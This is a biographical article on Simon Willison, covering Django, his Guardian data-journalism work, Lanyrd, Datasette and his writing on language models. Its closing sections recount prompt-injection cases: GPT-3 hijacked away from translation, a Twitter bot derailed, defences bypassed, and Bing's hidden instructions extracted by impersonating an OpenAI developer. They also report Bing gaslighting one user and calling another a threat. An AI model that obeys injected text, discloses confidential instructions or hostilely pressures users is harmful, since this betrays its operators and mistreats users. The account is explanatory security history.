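# Simon Willison: from Django to independent writing on language models

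## Django and newspaper software, 2002 to 2010

Simon Willison (born January 1981) is a British programmer. He co-created Django, which programmers use to build websites in Python, and later co-founded the conference directory Lanyrd and created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. Since 2022 he has become one of the most widely read independent writers on large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. He tries the tools himself and publishes what he finds on a blog he began as a student.

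Django is a web framework, which is reusable code for the parts most websites share, such as matching an address to a page and reading records from a database. Programmers who use it write only what is specific to their site. It is open source, so anyone may read, alter and reuse its code under a public licence. Willison began it at a newspaper in Kansas and later worked at the Guardian in London in data journalism, which is reporting that finds or tells a story by analysing and publishing data. He has admitted that he finds data journalism hard to define. In *Django Co-Creator*, a Django Chat podcast interview, he described a programmer working alongside journalists, building tools and doing analysis that help them find the stories in the data.

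### From a blog to Kansas

Willison started his blog on 12 June 2002, while studying computer science at the University of Bath. In one of that day's posts, Willison (2002) complained that blogging was harder than it looked. He had spent several days writing his own blogging software in PHP, a scripting language for websites, because he was too proud to use anything ready-made, and then could not think what to write. But he published 107 posts in the first month, and *One year of blogging* (Willison, 2003) marked the first anniversary with his thousandth entry.

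Some of those posts included code that other people picked up. *Twenty years of my blog* (Willison, 2022) singles out a JavaScript function from March 2003 that found the parts of a page matching a given style rule. It was part of the inspiration for jQuery, which became one of the standard libraries for programming web pages.

Adrian Holovaty, a developer at the Lawrence Journal-World in Lawrence, Kansas, also kept a blog, and he and Willison read each other's. On 31 May 2003 Holovaty posted that the newspaper's web department wanted a programmer with expert PHP skills and MySQL experience to work on its three sites. Bath offered its students a year in industry, so Willison wrote to ask whether the job could become a year-long placement. By late August he was in Lawrence for a couple of weeks of preparation, and the placement was due to start in October if his visa came through (Willison,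 2003, *I'm in Kansas*).

The paper was small, with a circulation of about 10,000 by Willison's estimate, but its owners had money and spent it on the web. They also ran the local television station and a broadband service, so the sites could try online video when few readers elsewhere had connections fast enough to watch it. Rob Curley, who ran the online department, liked large ideas and did not much care how his programmers built them.

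### "The CMS"

The notice had specified PHP, which both men knew well. They had built large sites in it and found that past a certain size the code became hard to keep clean. Mark Pilgrim's book *Dive Into Python* had won them over to Python, but none of the Python web frameworks of 2003 suited them. They wanted short, readable addresses, layout through style sheets, and a proper distinction between requests that fetch a page and requests that change something.

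Willison and Adrian Holovaty did not set out to write a web framework. According to Willison (2010), in *What is the history of the Django web framework?*, they were unsure whether mod_python, the module that let the Apache web server run Python code, would cope as their sites grew. They put a thin layer between it and their own code, so that if mod_python failed they would have to rewrite only the layer. The layer turned each incoming request into a Python object of their own design. The site's code matched the address to a function, which returned a response object, and the layer passed that to Apache. The module never failed them, but they kept the request and response objects, which became the first pieces of Django. The two wrote those objects together at one keyboard, along with the code for matching addresses and the template language, which fills a page layout with data.

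For most of this time they called the software "the CMS", short for content management system, the program a newspaper's staff use to enter and edit what its website publishes. It had to run several sites from one base and be able to replace lawrence.com, a guide to the town's gigs, venues and restaurants that Holovaty had written by himself in PHP. Willison likes to contrast this with Ruby on Rails, a Ruby framework that appeared in 2004. Rails was extracted from a finished product, Basecamp, whereas he and Holovaty kept extending the CMS until it could replace an existing site. The first page to go live was a weather page for the television station, 6 News Lawrence, followed by the station's whole site. By the end of Willison's year, Holovaty had rebuilt lawrence.com.

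The database part of the CMS took longest to get right. At first each kind of content needed its own repetitive block of code, which Willison and Holovaty copied, pasted and adjusted. While Willison was away for a week at the South by Southwest festival in 2004, Holovaty wrote a program that generated those blocks. By the public release, a neater mechanism had replaced the generator, which Willison (2005) describes in *Introducing Django*. The programmer writes a description of the data, listing what each record contains, which values are valid and what sort of form control an editor should see. From this, Django creates the database tables, the Python classes for reading and writing them, and a complete set of web pages where staff can add and edit records. For the public side of the site, the programmer still has to write the page addresses, the templates and a few lines of code to fetch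 the right records.

### Game

Game was the site that convinced Willison they had something special. It covered children's summer baseball and softball in Lawrence. Curley wanted his staff to cover the players "like they're the Kansas City Royals", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *GAME celebrates two years* (2005). In Willison's version, the team is the New York Yankees.

Holovaty (2004), in *'Game'*, described how the site's data was structured in the month the site launched. Each game record linked to two teams and a playing field. Each team linked to a coach and a league, and each league to its rules, its player agreement and a service that alerted parents by phone or e-mail when a game moved. Field records could include a 360-degree photograph. Two interns and an editor typed in the leagues, teams and fixtures, and the site then generated its pages from the database. The list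 of fields, for instance, came from a single query for every field in alphabetical order with the next few games at each. Team pages showed a schedule but no roster, to protect the children's privacy, although Willison's later descriptions of the site include player profiles.

Willison came up with Holovaty's favourite feature, which showed the weather forecast on pages for upcoming games. The station's weathermen already kept their forecasts in a database for the weather site, so the pages could look them up by date. The feature took about 15 minutes to add.

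It is less clear how long the whole site took. Willison wrote in 2005 that it took two days. In a 2015 talk, published with notes in *Happy 20th birthday Django!* (Willison, 2025), he said three days, which was the time left before the season when Curley came to them. On the podcast he said two weeks. Holovaty wrote at the time that he had been helping with it for "the past week or so". Most likely, the programming took a few days within a somewhat longer project, which is still very quick for a site of that size in 2004.

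### Who made Django

Willison has given a consistent account of who deserves credit for Django. He and Holovaty began the framework in October 2003. Willison helped hire his replacement, Jacob Kaplan-Moss, worked alongside him for about a month, and left in September 2004. He had no part in Django from then until its public release in July 2005. Back at Bath, not knowing whether the newspaper would ever release the code, he tried a project in Rails.

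Holovaty and Kaplan-Moss persuaded the company to release the framework as open source. They could point to the success of Rails and argue that a release would make hiring easier and let outside programmers improve the code. From what Willison heard, the argument that convinced the company was that it had run for years on other people's free software and ought to give something back. Holovaty named the framework after the guitarist Django Reinhardt.

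Other accounts list Wilson Miner among the creators. Willison credited Miner in his announcement with designing the project's website, and a few weeks later named him with Holovaty and Kaplan-Moss as the people behind 395 changes to the code since 13 July. That places Miner's work around the release, after the year in which Holovaty and Willison laid the foundations. Holovaty has the largest claim of the four to being Django's creator, since he was involved throughout, and eWeek's *Django*, an early trade-press article, called him the principal developer. Willison wrote in 2022 that the team had taken the software far beyond the state he left it in.

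### Yahoo and OpenID

After finishing his degree in 2005, Willison joined Yahoo, working from its UK office for a research team based in the United States. He stayed about a year and a half. Yahoo released almost none of his work in that time, though Fire Eagle, a location service he had worked on, became a product after he left. He then went freelance and devoted himself to OpenID, a system that let people sign in to many sites with one web address of their own, such as their blog's. From late 2006 he campaigned for it in posts, screencasts and conference talks, because he feared that a single company, probably Microsoft with its Passport service, would otherwise control sign-in across the web. OpenID did not become widely used. By 2022 he thought that was probably for the best, because it expected ordinary people to choose who looked after their security, and he could see why companies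 had preferred a short list of sign-in partners.

### The Guardian

In August 2008, Willison announced in *Back to full-time employment* (2008) that he would join the Guardian in mid-October as a software architect, working four days a week. The paper had built a large publishing system in Java with a big team, and now wanted some software built fast enough to keep up with the news. New staff met colleagues from across the building for coffee, and several of them told Willison to see Simon Rogers, the journalist who gathered figures for the printed graphics. Rogers kept hundreds of carefully sourced spreadsheets on his own hard drive.

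Willison's first news story at the Guardian came in November, when the membership list of the far-right British National Party appeared online. Biggs and Knauss (2011), in *Explaining membership in the British National Party*, attribute the leak to an expelled activist and count 13,009 people on the list. Willison's figure of 18,000 in the 2015 talk is too high. A court injunction prevented distribution of the names, and the newspaper did not want to print them. It wanted to show where the members lived without identifying any of them.

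Less than a week earlier, at the paper's first hack day, Willison had demonstrated a tool built on a map of the UK (Willison, 2008, *Hack Day at the Guardian*). The map was in SVG, a drawing format in which each region is a separate labelled shape that a program can recolour. *Hacking BNP data* (McAlister, 2008) quotes a colleague, Mat Wall, on how Willison reused the map. Willison wrote code that ran about 12,000 members' postcodes through TheyWorkForYou, a website about Parliament that can match a postcode to a constituency. He then added the results to his map, using denser colours for constituencies with more members. The job took about an hour. Readers saw one shade for each constituency and no names, addresses or postcodes. Constituencies have roughly equal populations, so the counts could be compared fairly without adjustment, and with an average of about twenty members in each, they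 did not identify anyone. The graphics department already worked in SVG, and the map was in the printed paper the next day.

On 10 March 2009, the Guardian made Rogers's spreadsheets public by launching a Datablog and a directory called the Data Store, with more than 80 data sets, according to Willison (2009) in *A few notes on the Guardian Open Platform*. The same launch opened over a million items of the paper's content to outside programmers. Willison wanted a less proprietary home for the data than Google Spreadsheets and experimented with alternatives, but Google's product was good enough to start with. In *Behind the Scenes at the Guardian Datablog*, Rogers recalls that a senior colleague had asked why anyone would want raw data. Rogers had expected an audience of developers, but found that most visitors wanted to know more about a subject in the news. Willison kept thinking about how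 best to publish such data, and this later influenced Datasette.

His largest project at the paper began that June. The Daily Telegraph had spent weeks publishing stories from a leaked, uncensored copy of the expenses claims of members of Parliament. On 18 June the House of Commons released its own version as thousands of unsearchable PDF files, with addresses and other details blacked out. The Guardian put the pages on a website and asked readers to go through them.

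Willison had about a week to build the Guardian's expenses site. He had reason to think that was enough, because the previous October he and some friends had rented a fort and spent a week there building WildlifeNearYou, a Django site where people recorded the animals they had seen. The expenses site was the Guardian's first live Django application and its first on rented Amazon servers. The servers cost about £50, he told Nieman Lab (*Four crowdsourcing lessons from the Guardian's spectacular expenses scandal experiment*, 2009). Readers pressed a button to see a page no one had reviewed, marked it as a claim or a receipt, and rated it from "not interesting" to "investigate this". Participation rose sharply when Willison added each MP's photograph.

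In the first 80 hours, 20,440 people reviewed 170,000 documents, well short of the hundreds of thousands in 18 hours that Willison remembered in 2015. Counts of the total also vary. Journalism.co.uk's *Guardian launches 'major crowdsourcing experiment' with MPs' expenses application* (2009) gives 700,000 documents, as does Willison's *Investigate your MP's expenses* (2009), published on launch day. A screenshot of the site's counter on one of his slides shows 221,220 pages reviewed and 237,612 to go, a total of 458,832, which is close to the 458,000 that Rogers gives. The familiar figure of about 450,000 is therefore the number of pages available to review, and readers had reviewed a little under half of them when the screenshot was taken.

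Readers never finished the task, and Willison (2009) explains why in *Crowdsourced document analysis and MP expenses*. The site asked them to copy out the sums on each page, which was far too much typing for a crowd whose interest faded with the story. The progress bar, measured against 400,000 pages, was depressing to look at. The button that fetched a random page used an inefficient database command that caused about 90% of the load and several crashes. The newspaper's reporters also had to wait 24 hours for a way to see what readers had found.

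A second batch of about 30,000 pages arrived in December 2009, and the team changed most of this. Readers now applied short tags from a list that the editors controlled. The site split the work into assignments, such as the pages of the shadow cabinet, each with its own progress bar, and credited readers on the home page for their discoveries. The button still had a bug, which at one point sent everyone to the same page until it had collected more than a thousand reviews. Even so, readers reviewed the whole batch.

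People disagreed about whether the exercise worked as journalism. In *Whatever Paul Waugh thinks, The Guardian's MPs Expenses crowd-sourcing experiment was no "total failure"*, Belam (2010), who worked at the Guardian, responded to a rival journalist's reported verdict on the first round. Belam conceded that readers could never have found the Telegraph's best stories in censored documents, but defended the project for its speed and for what the team learned. Rogers told Bouchart in an interview, in *Crowdsourcing Data at the Guardian Datablog*, that readers had produced plenty of tip-offs but no figures that the paper could confidently use.

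Willison left the Guardian in 2010. That June he married Natalie Downe, a web developer with whom he had built several side projects, and they set off to travel the world with their laptops.

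## Lanyrd, Eventbrite and Datasette

Willison and Downe hoped to pay for the trip with freelance work. This was difficult because clients often hadn't sent what they needed when they had an hour to spare. About three months in, they reached Casablanca, where both got food poisoning. It was Ramadan and the restaurants were shut, so they rented an apartment with a kitchen for two weeks. While they recovered, they built one of the side projects they had been discussing, a conference directory called Lanyrd, and put it online on 31 August 2010.

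### Lanyrd

Lanyrd users signed in with a Twitter account. The site looked up the people they followed, checked those names against its directory, and listed the conferences those people were speaking at or planning to attend. Willison had felt the need for this himself when, according to Xconomy's *Lanyrd* (2011), a colleague organised a mapping event in the office where he worked and he heard about it only on the day.

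Most social sites are of little use to the first people who join, because their friends are not there yet. Lanyrd avoided this problem by letting any user add a speaker to a conference under the speaker's Twitter name, even if the speaker had never visited the site. Users could not do the same for people in the audience, because only a speaker's appearance is public knowledge. Willison and Downe entered all the launch data themselves, covering just over 100 speakers. But as Willison pointed out when comparing Lanyrd with its rival Plancast, the best speakers often have thousands of followers, so the site could recommend something to many newcomers as soon as they joined. In *On Lanyrd, investing, and selling*, the company's first investor recalls going from an unfamiliar home page to screens full of friends' conferences in about 30 seconds, and immediately writing to Willison to ask about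 investing.

Xconomy reports that Lanyrd had 14,000 users on the first day. That probably counts visitors, because the Lanyrd figures Willison posted on 11 September show that 5,637 people had signed in. They had made 13,293 edits, and the directory had grown to 1,508 conferences. Anyone could change an entry, and the founders relied on users to correct mistakes, as Wikipedia does.

The founders had given little thought to heavy traffic. In Creative Bloq's *Lanyrd founders talk responsive design and acquisition*, Willison recalls that the site reached the TechCrunch home page the weekend after launch and broke straight away. He and Downe added servers and caching, and built a read-only mode to relieve some of the load. They were still travelling, sightseeing for half the day and programming for the other half. He told Django Chat that the company was just the two of them with laptops, though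 people wrote asking for the support department.

After two months of this they applied to Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in new companies and coaches them for three months. They filmed their application video in Luxor with an Egyptian temple in the background, but did not mention the temple. Y Combinator accepted them for winter 2011, which ended a honeymoon they had planned to last up to three years.

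They then moved to London. *How Lanyrd went from Casablanca to conference circuit* (Johnson, 2011) reported that Lanyrd had raised $1.4 million from investors including Index and PROfounders, and that Willison meant to spend all of it on staff. By then users were adding conferences on magic and criminology as well as technology. The founders wanted a permanent archive of slides and videos, since conference websites often went offline within a year. Later, users could sign in with LinkedIn or an email address instead of a Twitter account, according to Creative Bloq's *Lanyrd co-founder talks LinkedIn integration*.

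### The sale and the end of the site

Willison and Downe spent about two and a half years in London hiring people and trying to make the business model work. By 2013 they needed either a much larger investment or a buyer. Eventbrite, a San Francisco ticketing company, announced on 3 September that it had bought Lanyrd. The price was not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Eventbrite acquires Lanyrd and Eventioz to speed up its global expansion* (2013). A summary of one of Downe's talks dates the acquisition to August, which may be when the two sides signed.

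Eventbrite (2013) gave several reasons for the purchase in its press release. Lanyrd had organised and tagged data on nearly 40,000 events in 148 countries, which Eventbrite wanted to use to help people find events. Lanyrd's team also had experience of building for mobile phones. Eventbrite's site ran on Django, and the company was gaining both Willison, Django's co-creator, and Andrew Godwin, the creator of South, a tool for changing a Django site's database as its code changes. Willison knew Godwin from a freelance job.

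Eventbrite probably needed Lanyrd's engineers most. Willison has said Eventbrite's Django team was fantastic but small and had to grow quickly. The whole Lanyrd team moved to California with their families, eleven people in all, and in 2019 he said none of them had moved back.

The website did worse. Eventbrite promised to keep supporting it, and it ran for more than four years after the sale, although some accounts date its end to the sale itself. In January 2014, Willison (2014) was still recommending it as a working site in *Why was LinkedIn Events shut down?*. Tasche (2016) found in *Status of Lanyrd* that by December 2016 the site had barely changed since the sale and seemed to be offline more often than online. When support staff didn't answer him, Tasche contacted Eventbrite's press office, which told him the company was working on the outages and developing a plan for the site.

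Later, users could no longer log in to Lanyrd. In *Import your Lanyrd events*, Drew of Notist, a site where speakers post their slides, explained that this prevented them from using Lanyrd's full data export. A few web addresses still gave the names, dates and places of a user's conferences, so Notist built a tool to collect them. About four years after the sale, a developer copying Lanyrd's records of JavaScript conferences wrote in a project description, listed by the software catalogue ecosyste.ms, that the site was in "permanent lockdown".

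Lanyrd, which its founders had conceived as a permanent archive, came back online for a weekend at the end of January 2018. In *Backing up Lanyrd*, Aldrich (2018) describes saving his pages one at a time before the site could disappear again. It closed for good no earlier than that weekend, but the exact date is unclear.

Willison seems to have drawn a lesson from this kind of ending. Gay and Flagg's *Simon Willison* summarises a later talk in which he said that most startups eventually peter out, and gave that as a reason to make side projects open source.

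### Management at Eventbrite

Willison stayed at Eventbrite for about six years and was an engineering director there. By 2019 the company had engineers in five cities on three continents. The San Francisco and Spanish offices had almost no working hours in common, so the office in Mendoza, Argentina, became the link between them. He told Django Chat that finishing was the hard part of replacing old technology on a site that size. A company could move 95% of its code to a new system and still have to maintain the old one for the remainder. Eventbrite did retire the first version of its public programming interface in 2018, several years after it had said it would.

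Eventbrite's engineers used Tikibar, a toolbar that shows programmers debugging information about a Django site. Such tools can slow a site down. According to ecosyste.ms, the company designed Tikibar to be light enough to switch on selectively on the live site, and created its code repository in August 2014. In October 2017 Willison praised an addition by Brian Pitts, a profiler that repeatedly samples which function a program is running. The profiler draws the results as a flame graph, in which the widest bars mark the functions that take the most time.

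Gay and Flagg report that Willison stayed hands-on as a manager, but that his other duties kept him from writing code that a release depended on. He put his creative energy into side projects, including a search engine for the company's internal documents, which were scattered across several systems. A scheduled job copied them into a single database, and a web page let staff search it. He ran the database with Datasette, a side project of his own that became his main work.

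### Datasette

Datasette grew out of Willison's time at the Guardian, where he was frustrated that programmers found it awkward to get data out of Google Spreadsheets. In 2017 he was looking at new hosting services that ran a customer's program but gave it nowhere to save data, and expected customers to rent a database elsewhere. He realised that a program publishing finished data didn't need to save anything new. The data could be stored in a SQLite file, which holds a whole database, and uploaded with the program.

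Willison released the first version of Datasette on 13 November 2017 and named it after the cassette player for the Commodore 64 home computer. The software turns a SQLite file into a website where readers can browse and filter each table and download the results as JSON, a format other programs can read. They can also write their own queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

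Most websites try hard to avoid letting visitors run their own SQL queries. In an attack called SQL injection, an intruder smuggles a command into a site's database, perhaps to delete records or copy passwords. The launch post, *Datasette* (Willison, 2017), explains that the software can allow visitors' queries because it opens the file in read-only mode, so a query cannot damage the data. A query can still read everything in the file, so publishers have to leave out anything private before they upload it.

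A visitor could also tie up the server with a demanding query. Datasette therefore stops any query that runs for more than one second, unless the publisher sets a different limit, and returns at most 1,000 rows at a time. It also refused any query containing the word PRAGMA, a SQLite command that can change a database's settings. This crude filter would also block a search of US senators' tweets for the word "pragmatic". Willison got around this by writing the query with a placeholder and supplying the search term separately.

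Programmers seldom used SQLite for busy websites because it performs poorly when many people write to a database at once. Forbidding changes also avoided this problem. Because the data stays the same, a publisher who needs more capacity can run more copies of the same program and file.

The launch post includes an example from FiveThirtyEight, a news site that published the data behind its stories. One of its tables covers *The Joy of Painting*, the television programme in which Bob Ross painted landscapes. Each row is an episode, with a column for each thing that might appear in the picture. To find the episodes with clouds, mountains and bushes, a reader adds `?CLOUDS=1&MOUNTAINS=1&BUSHES=1` to the table's web address. Datasette turns this into a SQL query for the rows where all three columns contain a 1, and shows the matching episodes as a web page or as JSON. Readers can also write SQL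 directly for questions the filters cannot handle, such as how often each item appears across the series.

The web address for this database contained the label `fivethirtyeight-2628db9`. The characters after the hyphen are the start of a hash, a long code that a program calculates from the contents of the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and so a different address. This allowed Datasette to make the site faster by letting readers' browsers and Cloudflare, a service that keeps copies of web pages, store each page for a year. The second person to look for clouds, mountains and bushes would get a stored copy, and Datasette would have no work to do.

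Storing pages for that long would normally leave readers seeing old figures after the publisher had corrected them. Here a correction changes the hash and therefore the address, so the new address has no stored copy of the old page. Willison later set up an automated job that fetched and republished FiveThirtyEight's files every 24 hours.

Willison also built tools to prepare data for Datasette and publish it. Most organisations release data as plain-text tables called CSV files. His csvs-to-sqlite tool converts a folder of these files into one database, and a single command then puts the database online in about a minute. He also designed Datasette to accept plugins, add-ons that other programmers can write and release without his approval. One of his own plugins looks for columns of latitudes and longitudes and draws a map from them. He used it to plot about 200,000 trees that the city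 of San Francisco manages.

By mid-2019 Datasette was attracting serious attention, helped by a conference talk and a demonstration that anyone could try. Willison asked people to drag a file of Seattle's public art onto a web page, and they got a searchable site and a map without writing any code. But he had still written nearly all the plugins himself.

### Stanford and independence

On 1 May 2019 Willison announced that he had won a place on the John S. Knight (JSK) Journalism Fellowships at Stanford University, which would pay him to work on a project of his own for ten months from September. In *JSK Journalism Fellowships names Class of 2019-2020 (and I'm in it!)* (Willison, 2019), he said he aimed to give investigative stories more impact by expanding the open source tools journalists use to share their data. He told Django Chat that he had local newspapers in mind. The New York Times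 and the Washington Post could afford teams of programmers for this sort of reporting, while many smaller papers were struggling to stay in business.

Willison released Datasette 22 months before the fellowship began and based his application on it, although Gay and Flagg describe it as something he developed during the fellowship.

The fellowship gave him time to extend Datasette. Willison's posts from that year cover Datasette 0.40, a plugin called datasette-atom, a program for loading genetic data into SQLite, and work on a similar tool for personal photographs. He also took Stanford classes and a five-day workshop in design thinking. Much of this software was for general use rather than for newsrooms in particular. In December 2019, he identified installing and running the software as the biggest obstacle for newsrooms. His next priority was a version that he would host for them himself,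 by invitation.

That version took much longer than the fellowship. Willison was planning it in 2020 under the name Datasette Cloud, and he was still preparing to add billing when he launched its blog in August 2023. The service runs a separate copy of Datasette for each customer, so subscribers do not have to install or maintain anything.

The fellowship also changed what he wanted from a job. According to *Notes from Simon Willison's Interview on Software Misadventures*, he said in a 2024 podcast interview that it "completely ruined me", because after a year of choosing his own work he did not want anyone else to define it. He became a full-time independent developer of open source software. The sale of Lanyrd had not made him rich enough to stop thinking about income, and he took consulting work while he waited for Datasette to support him. He found working alone lonely and hoped to hire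 a team. He sometimes wished he had investors, who would have kept him to his goals.

Willison still had journalism in mind for Datasette and wanted a reporter to use it for a story that won a Pulitzer Prize. An early Datasette site published data from the FiveThirtyEight newsroom, but Willison built and ran it himself from files FiveThirtyEight had already made public, so it is weak evidence that newsrooms had adopted the tool.

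### Datasette in 2026

Datasette can now hold private data behind a login and accept changes to it, so it can no longer rely on the protections of 2017 alone. This shaped the design of Datasette Apps, a plugin Willison launched on 18 June 2026. It lets users add small web applications to a Datasette site, such as a searchable timeline built from its tables. He had first tried to imitate Artifacts, the feature of Anthropic's Claude that builds small applications on request. The Eventbrite search engine was an earlier model, also a web page that sent SQL to Datasette.

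An application of this kind might be faulty or malicious, and the site it runs on may hold confidential records. *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026) explains how he confines it. Each application runs in a sealed frame, where it cannot read the user's login details or anything else on the surrounding page. A rule that the application cannot remove blocks it from contacting outside websites, so it cannot send data to them. To read from the database, it passes a SQL query to the surrounding page, which runs the query only if the application has permission to use that database. Changing data is more dangerous, so an application can do so only through queries that a user has already written and stored.

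On 17 November 2026 Willison released a complete rewrite of Datasette Lite, which uses Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers, to run Datasette in the reader's browser instead of on a server. The first version, which he made in 2022 partly as a joke, ran Datasette in the background and pasted the resulting pages into the browser window. Browsers ignore scripts inserted this way, so maps, charts and other interactive features did not work.

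*Running the full server-side Datasette Python app in the browser* (Willison, 2026) describes how the new version solves the problem with a service worker, a script that can intercept a browser's requests before they leave the computer. When the browser requests a page, script or style sheet, the service worker passes the request to the copy of Datasette running in the background and returns the response as if it had come from a server, which lets scripts run normally. Each browser tab has a random code in its addresses, so several tabs can run different versions of Datasette without interfering with one another.

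Willison already uses it to demonstrate bugs. For a recent fault in how Datasette split results into pages, he posted one link that opened version 1.0a42, where the second page of results was empty, and another that opened 1.0a43, where he had fixed the fault. The "a" marks an alpha, or test, release. Nine years after the launch, Datasette had not yet reached a finished version 1.0.

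## Language models, prompt injection and a wider readership

By May 2022, six months before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Willison had spent a few months trying out GPT-3, a language model the company had released in 2020. He decided to test it on his own software, which he knew better than anyone else.

### A tutorial for Datasette

On 31 May he asked GPT-3 for "a step by step tutorial for getting started with Datasette" and kept pressing the button until it stopped adding paragraphs. He published the full output, with his own comments between the passages, in *A Datasette tutorial written by GPT-3* (Willison, 2022).

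Much of what GPT-3 wrote about Datasette was right. It gave the correct commands for installing and starting the software, and explained that users needed a SQLite file first. It even gave the correct port number, 8001, which is part of the address where Datasette appears on a user's own computer. Willison found this spooky and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on everything in GitHub, where programmers share their code.

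The mistakes were just as convincing. The tutorial described a search box on the home page that didn't exist, and gave a slightly wrong address for downloading a table as JSON. GPT-3 also made up a parameter called `_offset` for skipping rows, so that `_offset=100` would return rows 100 to 199. Willison had deliberately left such a parameter out of Datasette because it is inefficient on large tables, where the database has to work through every skipped row. Datasette instead uses `_next`, which marks where the next page of results begins. A newcomer would have had little reason to doubt `_offset`, since the same paragraph correctly described a real parameter, `_size`.

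Willison concluded that people had to check everything GPT-3 wrote, but that it was already useful for drafts and ideas. He asked it to write a page advertising Datasette Cloud, and thought the result was better than any of his own attempts.

His later posts about models follow the same method. He shows the prompt (the text a user gives the model) and the output, then explains what is wrong with the output. He also wanted readers to try the models themselves. When he asked on Twitter whether people had used GPT-3, the most common answer was that they didn't know how. He thought OpenAI had put people off by marketing it as an API, a service for programmers. *How to use the GPT-3 language model* (Willison, 2022), published on 5 June, showed readers a web page with a text box and a button. New users got $18 of free credit, and a query cost a few cents at most.

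In the RedMonk interview *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison said that AI kept dragging him away from his other projects until he began combining the two and looking at what language models could do for data journalism.

### Naming prompt injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data researcher, posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 failing to follow its instructions. He had asked it to translate text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to write a taunt instead of translating. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might be meant to trick it.

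The next day, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw and proposed calling it "prompt injection". Developers were already building products on GPT-3 by adding whatever the customer typed to the end of a fixed instruction and sending both to the model as a single text. A customer could type new instructions, and the model might follow those instead. Willison had a practical interest in the problem because he was experimenting with prompts that turned English questions into SQL queries.

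Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack he had to consider when he let visitors write their own queries in Datasette. A carelessly written website builds a database query by joining its own SQL to something a visitor has typed, such as a username. If the visitor types SQL into the username box, the database runs that too. In both attacks, a developer has joined trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the software that receives the combined text treats all of it the same way.

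Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which have a placeholder for the username and receive the username separately. The database then treats it purely as a value, even if it looks like a command. Willison's search of the senators' tweets used a query of this kind. He hoped that OpenAI could offer something similar, with one input for the developer's instructions and another for the text to work on, but said he had no idea whether this was feasible.

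Readers soon gave him reasons to doubt it. One pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs for instructions and text, and that it was vulnerable too. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around this. Others proposed using a second model to look for attacks. Marco Buono showed that an attacker could include instructions for that model as well.

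Within days, people were attacking a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022), hundreds of people joined in making it post ridiculous things, and the bot shut down. Willison told Ars Technica that he would be very surprised if any GPT-3 bot was safe. He expected little harm when only the person using a tool saw its output, though that person might embarrass the company with a screenshot.

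Willison was more worried in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), published on 16 September. He argued that a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would not be enough, because attackers would keep trying until one worked. They didn't need to be programmers, since they could write attacks in ordinary English. Developers could not prove that a prompt was safe by testing it, and a new version of the model might respond differently. Willison still hoped that AI companies would find a way to separate instructions from users' text, but he wanted formal research showing that it worked.

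### Who found the flaw

Willison named prompt injection but did not discover it. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, more than four months before Goodside's posts. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces emails from the time and notes that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble's researchers also described the problem in an academic paper shortly before Goodside made it widely known. Willison added a link to the paper at the end of his post.

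Preamble released its report in late September, once the flaw was in the news. Cefalu also claimed the discovery in a reader comment on the Schneier on Security blog post *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with being the first to report the flaw to OpenAI and Goodside with making it public.

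On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether "a prompt-injection attack" could do to services built on GPT-3 what SQL injection does to databases. Willison (2025) quoted the tweet on his blog in August 2025 and credited its writer with coining the term four months before he did. According to The Economist, Willison and others coined it independently.

In a talk that month, which he wrote up as *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025), he described coining and promoting new terms as one of his weirder hobbies. He had noticed people discussing a kind of attack that had no name, so he used his blog to try to name it. His main contribution was to get the name into common use and to keep explaining the problem to developers.

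### Bing

Willison reached a much wider public in February 2023, after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February and began letting people in from a waiting list. On 15 February, *Bing* (Willison, 2023) collected some of the strangest things that had happened since. Willison didn't have access yet, so all his examples came from other people.

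Dmitri Brereton had checked Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that Bing had invented figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's finances. Willison also repeated Brereton's complaint that Bing had described a cordless vacuum cleaner as having a cord. He later apologised to Bing in an update, because the vacuum cleaner also came in a version with a cord.

A Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would be released in December 2022. The user then asked for the date, and Bing gave it as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and finally demanded an apology, providing a button for the user to admit the mistake.

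The title of the post, *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"*, came from Bing's conversation with Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich. He had got Bing to print its hidden instructions by pretending to be a developer at OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. The instructions included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. Von Hagen then asked Bing what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweets about the instructions, and called him a potential threat.

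Willison thought the screenshots were unlikely to be fake because they resembled so many other reports. They amused him, and he reminded readers that Bing was predicting what text should come next, not having an existential crisis. Its training data evidently included a lot of science fiction.

Willison suspected that Bing had gone wrong because Microsoft had skipped training with human feedback, which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT and in which people picked out the best replies. Von Hagen's document made him think Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead, one of which asked for "interesting, entertaining and engaging" responses. Nine days later, in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023), he quoted another explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive. Parakhin said that in long, rude conversations, the model stopped distinguishing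 the user's messages from its own and began predicting the user's next message instead of its reply. He also mentioned that his team had revised Bing's prompt many times. Willison took this as support for his theory, but it shows only that Microsoft used written instructions to control Bing's behaviour, not that it skipped training with human feedback.

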